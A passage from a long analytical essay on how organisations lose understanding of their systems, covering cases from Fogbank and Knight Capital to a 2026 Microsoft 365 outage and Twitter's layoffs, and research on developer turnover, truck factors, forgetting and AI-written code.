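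The US Navy faced a similar gap in 2007, when it had no new submarine class in design for the first time since it began building nuclear submarines. RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) warned that losing the ability to design them could make the next design late and expensive, and put the submarine's performance and safety at risk. The Navy had asked RAND to compare the cost of keeping skilled people through a gap with the cost of letting them go and rebuilding later, a comparison that is missing for Fogbank.

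The summary of *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) concludes that keeping them was cheaper. If the next design started in 2014 and took 15 years, as the report assumed, the cheapest course was for Electric Boat to keep at least about 800 designers and engineers during the gap and for the other yard, Newport News, to keep about 1,050. These totals include people the yards needed anyway for remaining work, and they rise or fall by a few hundred under other plausible assumptions. The Navy's design centre at Carderock would need another $30 million to $35 million a year, or $210 million to $245 million over the seven years from 2007 to 2014.

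These estimates are projections from a model, and they assume that the Navy will order another class. If it never does, the money spent on idle designers buys nothing, so the case for keeping a skill depends on how likely somebody is to need it.

Designers who are paid to stay may still lose their skills. Schank and colleagues suggested that the designers could improve the existing Virginia class or work on submarines that the Navy might never build, but doubted that this would preserve their skills as well as a real new design would. They preferred to start designing the next class early, in 2009, and spread the work over 20 years. The yards would then need no surplus staff, and the total cost could be lower than for any 15-year design. However, parts of the design might be out of date by the time the first boat was launched. Bainbridge's argument that operators keep usable knowledge by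 doing the work applies here too.

### Chips that nobody can fully explain

Chip designers find out sooner than submarine builders whether they have understood their design. Before manufacture, they use simulation and other methods to check that the design meets its specification, a process called functional verification. If a serious fault gets through, they have to correct the design and pay for another round of manufacture.

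Siemens, which sells verification software, and Wilson Research survey the chip industry every two years. In their 2024 survey, 14% of custom chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing run, down from 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020. Logic or functional faults were the most common reason for another manufacturing run. Engineers traced these faults to design errors and to specifications that had changed or were wrong or incomplete.

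A fall this steep fits the idea that systems are outgrowing the teams that build them, but the survey did not test what engineers understood. Chips have also become larger and more varied, schedules may have become tighter, and an engineer who understands a chip can still make a design error. The problems with specifications are closer to the B61 case, because engineers can verify a chip thoroughly against a specification that is wrong.

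Some engineers now accept designs that they cannot explain. In 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University published a method for designing components of wireless chips with AI. An engineer specifies how the component should treat signals at different frequencies. A search program then tries out vast numbers of metal patterns, which it can do quickly because a neural network has been trained to predict each pattern's electromagnetic behaviour. The resulting layouts look almost random, unlike the regular shapes that engineers draw from known templates. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand these layouts, although the layouts can perform better than conventional ones.

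The team checked its designs by having chips made and measuring them. The engineers knew the physics and what they had asked for, but could not explain why each piece of metal was there. This may matter little for such a component, because if the requirement changes, an engineer can run the search again and measure the result, much as a programmer recompiles a program without reading the machine code. Sengupta also warned that the method can produce faulty designs that human designers have to correct. They can do that only while they still know how such circuits should behave.

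A processor has far more possible behaviours than a wireless component, so engineers learn less by measuring it. In March 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent, Design Conductor, had designed a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word requirements document. The processor followed RISC-V, a public standard that defines what each instruction must do. Verkor checked the design in simulation against a standard RISC-V reference model. The agent also produced a complete physical layout, but nobody had manufactured the chip.

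Engineers around the world had already agreed what a correct RISC-V processor does, which made the check unusually strong and allowed the requirements document to be short. A team designing a chip for a new purpose would have to write its own reference model. Agreement with the reference model shows that the processor gave the right results on the programs Verkor ran, but not that anyone at the company understood why the agent had arranged the processor as it did.

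### How far the cases generalise

Fogbank and Astute show that organisations with large budgets and strong reasons to remember can still lose knowledge they need. They also show how knowledge is lost in ways a survey would probably miss, such as when a production step relied on an impurity nobody had noticed. They are very little evidence of how common such losses are, because people write case histories about failures. GAO chose Fogbank and the B61's plastic because they were among the most significant technical problems affecting cost and schedule, so an old material that engineers had remade without trouble would not have been in the audit. RAND later compared five submarine programmes from the United States, Britain and Australia, which are too few to estimate how often knowledge is lost, though they can suggest lessons.

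Outright loss of a technology seems to be rare. *We rarely lose technology* reviews the usual examples, from Greek fire to Roman concrete, and argues that important technology tends to survive in documents or in objects that later engineers can take apart. *Technically Lost* describes an earlier exchange in which people proposed extinct technologies, including eight-track players and the boarding bridges of Roman warships, but every one survived in some form. *We rarely lose technology* does count Fogbank as lost for a time. It questions whether engineers ever remade it, although the US National Nuclear Security Administration had announced by 2009 that they had.

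These essays count knowledge as lost only when nobody anywhere can still make the thing, but an engineering team needs the knowledge within reach when it has to make a change. The first essay explains the loss of Fogbank by grouping it with other military secrets, which disappear easily because few people are allowed to know them. A company's private code is in a similar position. Thousands of engineers understand how databases work, but perhaps four people have ever understood how a particular insurer calculates its refunds.

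The cases don't give an average cost either. The W87 programme ran more than $300 million over budget and about two years late, far worse than Fogbank. GAO mainly blamed management, but also cited the difficulty of restarting a deteriorated production complex and training its technicians. No one has divided the extra cost between the two causes. The cost of a lapse also depends on the tools available when somebody has to repair it. By 2007, better computer models had given the weapons agency more confidence in a substitute for Fogbank, so it depended less on recovering the original process than it had in 2000.

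To find out how often knowledge is lost, researchers would have to start with halts in production instead of known failures. They could list every material and component that the weapons complex stopped making after the Cold War (including Fogbank), identify which ones engineers later tried to make again, and record how long each attempt took and what it cost.

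## Case histories from software

A factory can stop making a material, as the American weapons complex did with Fogbank, but software that people depend on rarely stops running for long. Its owners usually discover a gap in their knowledge when the software fails or when they have to change it. People then tend to blame lost understanding, but they use that phrase for different situations. Sometimes nobody in the organisation knew the fact that mattered, or someone knew it but the people in charge never asked. In other cases the knowledge would not have helped, because nobody could have acted on it in time or because the cause lay elsewhere. Hiring back a retired programmer only helps if that person knows something the current staff don't know and could use.

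### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it mistakenly made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The fullest record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm.

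The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router had an old feature called Power Peg. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the router once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence to use it for something else. They did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was complete.

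In July 2012, Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

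When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order.

From about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight had sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring tool did not display the limit and could not stop the trading. Technical staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then started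 Power Peg on those servers as well.

The immediate cause was a deployment error, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the event. Nobody knew the deployment had missed a server. Even someone who understood the router's design perfectly would have had to check the server to find out.

Lost understanding better explains why one missed server was so dangerous. Probably nobody knew that the 2005 change had broken Power Peg's counter, since the SEC called the damage inadvertent and Knight had never tested for it. But somebody knew in 2012 that the old code was still there and which flag started it, because Knight planned to delete the code and reuse the flag.

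Removing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software failures. Here it made things worse only because of what the flag used to mean, and anyone who had that in mind could have predicted the result. The people who planned the change presumably knew the flag's old meaning a few days earlier. Either the staff making the repair didn't ask them, or nobody made the connection under pressure. The order doesn't give the time of the attempted repair, so we can't tell how much of the loss came after it.

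Knight could also have prevented most of the loss without understanding the fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it and no automatic limit that would have done so. Staff left the router running while they worked on a diagnosis, and each minute cost about $10 million on average. The router was the kind of process Bainbridge considered manageable, one that people can simply shut down.

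The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls, so its investigators looked for missing controls and had less reason to ask what the programmers understood. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under that rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old systems in the US government

Knight's trouble came from code it had stopped using, but government agencies depend every day on code whose authors retired long ago. A GAO review published in July 2025 identified 11 federal legacy systems, at 10 agencies, as most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known security weaknesses and four ran on unsupported hardware or software, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. FedManager's news summary, *GAO*, gives the age of agencies' legacy systems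 as 23 to 59 years and adds that few available workers have the skills to support the Department of Education's COBOL, a business programming language from 1959.

GAO identifies the systems by codes instead of names. One Treasury system was already on GAO's 2019 list of critical systems. It holds taxpayer data, and many processes at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) depend on its output. It is written in COBOL and an old assembly language, and both GAO and the Treasury had raised concerns about how maintainable it was and about staff leaving. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* suggests it could be the Individual Master File, the central record of individual taxpayers' accounts, which dates from the 1960s.

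Staff departures directly affect how well an organization understands its systems, but a program's age and language do not. An agency where three people thoroughly know a fifty-year-old program may be in a better position than a company whose AI agent wrote a program last month. Judging the risk at the IRS would require knowing how many people can still predict what a change to the master file will do, and how soon they can retire.

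The cost figures are also easy to misread. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and about 80% of that goes on running and maintaining existing systems, both modern and old, according to a GAO podcast on the review (2025). The ten critical systems on the 2019 list together cost about $337 million a year, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). That is well under 1% of the total, and it mostly pays for running and maintaining those systems, whether or not anyone understands the code.

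Agencies have been slow to replace these systems. By February 2025 they had finished three of the ten modernisations on the 2019 list. They planned to complete four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and one had no planned date. Lost understanding could be one reason. Poor planning is another, and the evidence for it is more direct, because only three agencies had documented plans that followed good practice. The agencies had also not yet fixed security weaknesses that GAO lists as known.

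Knowledge of old code doesn't help when the fault is elsewhere. In 2018, electronic filing of tax returns failed for much of the deadline day. The IRS traced the failure to fairly new hardware supporting the master file, not to the decades-old program.

### COBOL and the unemployment claims of 2020

In spring 2020, new weekly claims for unemployment benefits in the United States rose from under 300,000 to more than six million within weeks. Claims websites crashed, and many people waited months for money. On 4 April, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, and a shortage of COBOL programmers became a popular explanation for the failures across the country.

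New Jersey's COBOL system kept working, according to the historian Mar Hicks in *Built to Last* (2020). The trouble was in the newer website, written in Java, through which people filed claims. This account contradicts the explanation's assumption that the old COBOL programs failed. Florida had replaced its old system in 2013 for about $77 million, and the replacement performed so badly in 2020 that the state handed out paper forms.

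There is better evidence that old systems slowed payments. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, by the economist Michael Navarrete, compares states that still used COBOL for unemployment claims with states that did not. Long delays increased more in the COBOL states, and consumer spending there fell further. Those states may have neglected their benefit offices in other ways too, but the result suggests that the old systems mattered.

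However, Navarrete compared systems, not staffing, so the result doesn't show that a shortage of programmers caused the delays. The strongest argument that it did comes from changes to the rules. Congress extended benefits to self-employed people and added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. It chose a flat sum partly because officials said many states could not quickly reprogram their systems to pay each person a share of their former wages. A state with more people who understood its system might have reprogrammed it sooner.

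Like Naur's group B, a volunteer who knew COBOL would have brought domain expertise but, at least at first, would not have understood how New Jersey's programs calculated a benefit or why they did it that way.

State auditors in Florida had reported faults in the new system in 2019, but the state had not fixed them. Better understanding of the system would also have done little to help staff handle the number of claims, because they had to examine many of them by hand. The shortage of COBOL programmers may have slowed rule changes in some states, but it does not explain the crashes well.

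### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their email for almost 24 hours. The failure began in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. In its final incident report, published eight days later, Microsoft (2026) blamed a latent defect in Windows. The defect affected a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not present in the standard version of Windows.

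Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in an update that fixed an earlier problem on the gateway servers. The update was rolled out over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Under heavy load, though, it led to lock contention, in which many processes wait for something that only one of them can use at a time. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft missed the defect because it had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

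Three ordinary events then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which the preliminary report attributed to "an unrelated issue" and the final report to planned maintenance. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Servers began to freeze, and the system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which froze in turn. Within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The failure spread despite barriers meant to confine it to one region.

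Probably nobody knew about the defect before the outage, but somebody at Microsoft presumably knew that the test machines had fewer cores than many of the servers in use. The company might have found the defect if anyone had asked whether that difference mattered, though the question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

Once the servers were failing, the engineers struggled partly because they had to put together what different people knew. They took about three hours to establish that the load was rising because servers had dropped out, not because more people were using the service. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) describes internal memos saying that they exchanged over 11,000 messages, hundreds an hour, in 11 separate chats as they tried to keep track of one another's theories and decisions. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red”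 After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems and that one vice president compared the situation to a "fog of war".

Yet a quick, correct diagnosis would not have ended the outage quickly. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not easily reverse one that was several months old, and waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it was restarted. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour, and they started to install it about 15 hours after the outage began. Some of those hours went on finding the cause, which only a better understanding of the system would have shortened, and some went on building the fix.

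*Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage. *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (Hindustan Times, 2026), published on 13 November, two days before the preliminary report, had linked the failure to worries that engineers can't keep up with the code that agents write. Microsoft's statement concerns agents, so it doesn't settle whether a programmer used an AI assistant to write the July update. But the known facts can be explained without one, because tests on the wrong hardware would have missed the same defect in code that a person had written by hand and understood well.

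Staff cuts may also have contributed to the outage. Microsoft had cut thousands of jobs over the previous year, and those cuts could have removed people who knew the gateway, but the timing alone is no evidence that they did. *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the company also offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees less than three weeks before the outage. That offer cannot explain the defect, because it came after the July update.

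### Twitter after the layoffs

Twitter's experience suggests that departures alone do not bring a large system down within weeks. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees in early November. Hundreds more left later that month after he demanded that they commit to long hours of intense work. Some of the engineers who left expected the site to break during the football World Cup, which began on 20 November and always brings heavy traffic, but it stayed up. In April 2023 Musk told the BBC that about 1,500 people remained.

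Matthew Tejo, who had worked on the reliability of Twitter's servers for several years, gave one reason in *Why Twitter Didn't Go Down* (2022). He and his colleagues had automated much of the work of running the caches, the servers that store frequently used data for quick access. When one of these servers broke, software could take it out of use and replace it without anyone's help. The departed staff had left part of their knowledge in this software, which fits Monperrus's claim that code can hold knowledge, at least for problems its programmers had foreseen.

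Several things did fail, mostly when people changed something. At Christmas 2022, Musk had servers moved hurriedly out of a data centre in Sacramento, although his infrastructure managers had said the move would take many months. Problems followed for weeks. Musk later told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he had been assured the other data centres could take over, but that nobody had told him about 70,000 direct references to Sacramento in the code. The managers knew the move was risky. CNN reported that in September 2022, after a heatwave had shut down the same data centre, an executive warned colleagues in writing that losing another might leave some users without service. It is less clear whether anyone knew about all the references, and Musk overruled the people best placed to find out.

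On 8 February 2023, Twitter wrongly told many users that they had reached their daily limit for posts. The newsletter Platformer reported that an employee had accidentally deleted data from the internal service that set such limits, and that the team responsible for the service had left the previous November. Of the Twitter failures, this one comes closest to a case in which nobody knew how the system worked, because the people who would have known had left. On 6 March, links and images stopped working after a faulty change to the interface that other programs use to access Twitter. Platformer reported that a single engineer had been handling the project. Musk said that a small change had massive consequences and called the code extremely brittle.

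It is hard to say how much worse Twitter's reliability became. *The New York Times* reported that NetBlocks, which monitors internet disruptions, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. One bad month is a small sample, and the company was also changing its product and cutting its hardware costs. An outage also doesn't necessarily show lost understanding, since an engineer who understands a system perfectly can still delete the wrong data.

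Naur considered a program dead when nobody could still change it intelligently. The months when Twitter simply stayed up are therefore no evidence against him, though people sometimes cite its survival as proof that worries like his are exaggerated or that most of its engineers were unnecessary. The changes Twitter's remaining staff made are better evidence. Within months they introduced longer posts, public view counts and a new paid subscription, which they could hardly have done if nobody understood the program. But they also broke the site several times while making changes, which is roughly what Naur would predict for code whose authors have left.

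Both observations make sense if a company can lose its understanding of some parts of a large program while keeping its understanding of others. Twitter consisted of many services that different teams had built. Around 1,500 people remained, and some of them still understood the services they worked on. The service that set posting limits had lost its whole team, but it kept working for three months before an employee deleted its data.

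## What code repositories show about departures and forgetting

Twitter's posting-limit service had lost its whole team, but outsiders learned of this only because the service broke. Researchers can look for code whose team has left without waiting for a failure, because version control systems such as Git record who changed each line and when. They can also apply the same rule to thousands of projects, including those that never had any trouble. But the records contain only edits, so researchers have to infer from them what anybody knew.

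### From edits to knowledge

A common measure, the degree of authorship, scores each developer on each file by whether they created it and how many changes they have made to it compared with other people. A simpler rule credits each line to whoever changed it last. In a comparison on ten projects described in *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (2022), both methods and a plain count of commits (saved sets of changes) identified the people who maintained a file about equally well.

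*Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) describes a study in which Fritz and colleagues questioned 19 Java developers about files they had worked on. Those who worked on a file regularly tended to be more familiar with it. But edit history can be a poor guide to what a particular developer knows. A developer can correct the same spelling mistake in fifty files without understanding any of them, and a reviewer can know a module thoroughly without ever editing it. Nassif and Robillard credited each line to its last editor, and pointed out that this method counts a line holding a single bracket as much as a complete statement. In *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Robillard called such file-based models of knowledge "very approximate".

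### The truck factor

The best-known measure built on authorship is the truck factor, an estimate of how exposed a project is to departures. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) describes a widely used algorithm for estimating it. The algorithm finds each file's main authors, then removes the developer who is a main author of the most files. It repeats the removal until more than half of the files have no main author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

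Suppose a project has ten files, and A is the main author of five, B of three and C of two. Removing A orphans five files, exactly half, so the algorithm continues. Removing B as well orphans eight, so the truck factor is two. If A had been the main author of one more file, the truck factor would have been one. The truck factor describes the worst case, since the project could lose B and C and still have a main author for half its files.

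Most popular open-source projects depend on one or two people by this measure. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, calculated truck factors for 1,932 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was one in 57% of them and two in another 25%.

### When all the core developers leave

Avelino and colleagues then looked for projects that had lost every developer counted in their truck factor. They treated a developer as gone if their last commit was at least a year older than the repository's newest commit. They found that 315 projects (16%) had lost all their core developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new developer did enough work to become a core developer. In most of the surviving projects, only one new developer did.

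In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 GitHub projects and found far worse results. About 90% of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer.

The choice of projects probably explains part of the difference. Avelino and colleagues began with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages, while Nourry and colleagues required only 20 stars (a mark of interest from users) and ten contributors. The definition of departure probably matters too. Nourry and colleagues counted developers as gone after a year without commits, even if nobody else was working on the project. A library that needs no more changes would therefore count as having lost its developers. Under the 2019 rule used by Avelino and colleagues, it would not if a core developer had made the newest commit.

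Some apparent departures are only long breaks. Calefato, Gerosa and colleagues studied 538 core developers in 18 open-source organisations and found that all of them took breaks (*Will You Come Back to Contribute?*, 2021). Developers who had been away for a year or more still had a 21% to 26% chance of returning. Avelino and colleagues found that about 18% of the core developers in their data had returned after more than a year without a commit.

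Even when the departures are real, lost knowledge may not be why a project was abandoned. A project whose only maintainer leaves also loses that person's working hours, and perhaps nobody else wants to do the work. Its users may have moved to something better. Avelino and colleagues sent a survey to 144 developers who had revived projects, and 33 replied. Of the 27 who answered a question about barriers, seven mentioned lack of time, five lack of access to the main repository and three lack of experience. None reported difficulty understanding the code. However, the survey went only to people who had succeeded, so it would have missed anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

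In 41% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had made their first commit after the old ones left. This may not contradict Naur, who thought newcomers had to learn a program by working with people who already understood it, because developers who stop committing can still answer questions. When surveyed about what had helped, 12 of 29 respondents mentioned friendly and active owners or members.

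The full title of the 2024 paper calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities. The results do not support that. Nearly three quarters of the projects that lost all their core developers never attracted another, and Nourry and colleagues describe core developers as vital to a project's longevity. They showed that the loss is common but did not show that it is harmless. The title would be easier to defend if most of the abandoned projects were no longer wanted, but the researchers did not measure that.

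The two studies also found opposite results on which abandoned projects survive. In the 2019 study, the survivors were younger and had fewer commits than the other abandoned projects, while in the 2024 study they were older and had more commits.

### How much is lost at once

Companies usually lose only some of their developers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of such departures on a project at the telecommunications company Avaya and on Google's Chrome browser. They considered a file abandoned once people who had left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines, and they counted the newly abandoned files in each quarter.

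At Avaya, the median loss was 130 files a quarter and the mean was 209. Using two measures that banks apply to rare investment losses, Rigby and colleagues estimated that Avaya would lose at least 642 files in the worst 5% of quarters, and an average of 797 in those quarters. These two estimates are rough because the researchers extrapolated them from only eight quarters of data.

Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects and found the same pattern of small losses interrupted by occasional large ones. The average loss in the worst 5% of quarters was between 1.9 and 11.4 times the overall mean. In the image editor GIMP, at least half of the quarters brought no loss, but the worst 5% averaged 65 files. A team that has replaced departing members without trouble for years may therefore not have experienced how large a loss turnover can cause.

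In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. A file leaves the abandoned category only when someone deletes it or current developers edit enough of it, so some of these files probably stayed there because they worked and nobody needed to change them.

Both teams also simulated departures by removing developers at random. The simulated losses were mostly larger than the real ones, perhaps because developers who have contributed a lot are less likely to leave. Rigby and colleagues concluded that simple truck factor estimates exaggerate the potential loss.

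The people who take over abandoned files are often already familiar with the system. Wilson (2021), in a review of the study, quotes its finding that 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience. In Chrome the figure was 54%. Such a developer may not know the file but will often know the code around it, and the 90% rule doesn't count that knowledge.

### Departures, arrivals and defects

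An abandoned file does harm only if someone later changes it incorrectly or cannot change it at all. Three studies examined whether code has more defects where people have recently left or joined, and their results conflict.

In a 2010 study of a large software project at Avaya, Audris Mockus found that customers were more likely to report defects in code affected by recent departures from the organisation, but not in code affected by arrivals. In a 2011 review of the study, *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, Aranda suggests that newcomers may have done no damage because they started with simple tasks. Measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although technical complexity mattered more.

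Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (2015), found the reverse. They divided five open-source projects into modules and compared two consecutive six-month periods before a release. Newcomers were people who contributed only in the later period, and leavers only in the earlier one. The researchers counted the lines each group added or deleted in each module. They then read the commits to identify bug fixes made after the release, and divided the number of fixes by the module's size. Modules with more newcomer activity needed more fixes for their size, and the correlation was statistically significant in three of the five projects. Leavers' activity showed no significant correlation in any of them.

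Foucault and colleagues concluded that newcomers' activity harms quality, but their evidence for this is weak. In four of the five projects, more activity by developers who stayed was also associated with more fixes. A module under heavy development probably has more newcomers, more established developers and more bugs. The researchers tried to separate these influences with regression models, but the models fitted poorly and the factors overlapped too much. They also warned that they had no data on who introduced the bugs.

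Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied Mockus's model to Chrome, using directories instead of files. Directories with more co-owners, the developers who share responsibility for the code, had more customer-reported defects and tended to have more people joining and leaving. After they normalised for the number of co-owners, having more leavers or more joiners was associated with *fewer* defects, a result they called unexpected.

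Normalising makes sense, because losing two of four co-owners is worse than losing two of twenty, but it may have produced part of the result. If one person left each directory, the share who left would be highest in directories with few co-owners, which have fewer defects anyway. A high share of departures would then be associated with fewer defects even if departures did nothing to reduce them. The model also included the number of co-owners as a separate factor, which should have removed some of this effect.

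Another possible explanation is that the organisations differed. Donadelli and colleagues noted that during Mockus's study, layoffs were common at Avaya and the company was experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome's team was growing rapidly. A laid-off developer may have no time to explain unfinished work and no successor to explain it to. A growing team is more likely to have colleagues who can take over.

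In the five open-source projects, at least 80% of the developers in any period were newcomers or leavers, so many of those who left had probably contributed little and took little knowledge with them. But some newcomers did more than simple starter tasks. In Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the most active newcomers to one module included a new employee of the company behind Ansible and two engineers from a cloud provider, who were building a plugin for their employer's service.

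The measures of quality could also give different results for the same events. Customers report defects in features they use, while developers need time and knowledge to fix bugs. A team that has lost its experts might fix fewer bugs, which would make its code look better by Foucault and colleagues' measure.

Counts of departures can also miss people who stay with the company but are no longer available. Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies, and one developer described a team that had moved to another project and was too busy to answer questions about its old one. Foucault and colleagues counted developers who moved between modules and found that these moves had almost no effect on quality.

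Mockus's study is the best evidence of harm because it concerns paid staff and defects that reached customers. But it doesn't show how much of the harm came from lost understanding, since layoffs can also leave the remaining staff overworked or demoralised. Together, the three studies suggest that the damage depends on who leaves, how suddenly they go and who remains, so a team cannot assume its own turnover will have the effect Mockus found.

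### Forgetting one's own code

Developers who stay also lose knowledge of what they wrote. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, surveyed developers of open-source projects about how familiar they were with their files. The researchers compared the answers with the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, which describes how memories fade without effort to retain them. In a common form of the curve, the share remembered after time t is

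R = e^(−t/s),

where s is the strength of the memory. With an invented strength of 100 days, a developer would retain 74% after 30 days, 37% after 100 days and less than 3% after a year. Krüger and colleagues concluded that the curve applies to source code too, and that developers remain more familiar with files they have worked on repeatedly.

The expertise score that Cury and Avelino use also allows for forgetting. With rounded coefficients, a developer's score for a file is

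A developer's score for a file is 5.28 + 0.23 ln(1 + lines added) + 0.36 (if they created the file) − 0.29 ln(lines in the file) − 0.19 ln(1 + days since their last commit to it).

A month away lowers the score by about 0.67 points and a year away by about 1.15, so more than half of the first year's loss comes in the first month. The loss over the year is about three times what a developer gains by having created the file. After that the decline is slow, and a second year lowers the score by only about another 0.13 points. The Ebbinghaus formula, with a fixed strength, instead predicts that almost nothing will eventually remain. The difference matters for legacy systems, where a team may be deciding whether to call someone who last saw the code ten years ago.

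The survey by Krüger and colleagues measured how well developers thought they remembered their code, which may differ from how well they could explain it. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) proposed a more direct test, a controlled experiment in which groups would see source code at different intervals. It is also unclear how much harm forgetting does. *Breaks and Code Quality*, which planned to compare code quality before and after developers' breaks, reported that no earlier study was known to have done so.

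### When agents write the commits

Measures of authorship treat the person credited with a change as the person who wrote it. Suppose that in the ten-file project an agent wrote three of A's five files, and A merged them without reading them. The repository still lists A as their author, so the truck factor is still two. But nobody understands those three files, even before anyone leaves. If B leaves, nobody understands six of the ten files, so the true truck factor is one, and B is the critical person instead of A.

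Cury and Avelino estimated how much such a correction would matter. They found source files whose developers had linked to the ChatGPT conversations they used, and calculated that the developers had copied an average of 39% of the code. Then, in 24 well-known projects, they randomly selected between 10% and 50% of the files each developer had worked on and removed 39% of the lines credited to the developer in those files. The truck factor fell in 86 of 120 cases and rose in one. With half of the files affected, it fell from 604 to 564 for Linux but stayed at six for Facebook's React.

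The simulation shows how sensitive the measure is, but not that anyone understood less, because Cury and Avelino assumed from the start that developers learn less from copied code. The simulated change was also mild. Removing 39% of the lines added lowers the score by only about 0.11 points, however large the contribution, because the score uses the logarithm of those lines. Coding agents can write entire files, and a developer who lost credit for all 500 lines of a file would drop by 1.44 points, more than for a year's absence.

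To make this correction, researchers have to know which commits agents wrote. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used several detection methods in a census of 180 million repositories. Some agents leave no identifying signature on their commits, and *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to detect those commits.

Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that better detection of AI-written code would not solve the problem. A developer who merges an agent's module may have studied it, skimmed it or not looked at it, and the authorship record is the same in each case. Removing the agent's lines from the data would wrongly treat a developer who studied the module as knowing nothing about it. Wheeler concludes that AI has invalidated the truck factor and every related measure, and that no reweighting of authorship data can repair them. Researchers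 would have to test whether developers can, for example, predict the system's behaviour or find where a change belongs.

Wheeler is right that authorship cannot show whether a particular developer understands a particular piece of generated code. Wheeler also makes the stronger, empirical claim that authorship and understanding are no longer correlated in such code, but offers no new data for it. Developers who merge many changes to a module may still tend to know it better than colleagues who have never opened it, because they wrote the requests, watched the tests fail and asked for corrections. Authorship would then still be evidence of understanding, though weaker than before.

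Wheeler expects AI-heavy systems with a healthy truck factor but poor understanding to take longer to recover from unfamiliar failures, and he expects that the truck factor will not predict which systems those are. As he acknowledges, nobody can test this until there is a way to measure understanding across a whole team and system. Researchers could run a smaller test now by asking developers to explain files they had committed, some written by hand and some by agents, and comparing how well authorship scores predict the quality of the explanations in each group.

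## Experiments on how well developers understand code written with AI

Researchers can test whether developers understand the code they commit, which the commit itself doesn't show, but until recently they rarely did. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig checked a survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested people on code they had produced themselves. Researchers usually gave participants code written by someone else, and often assumed that people understand what they have just written.

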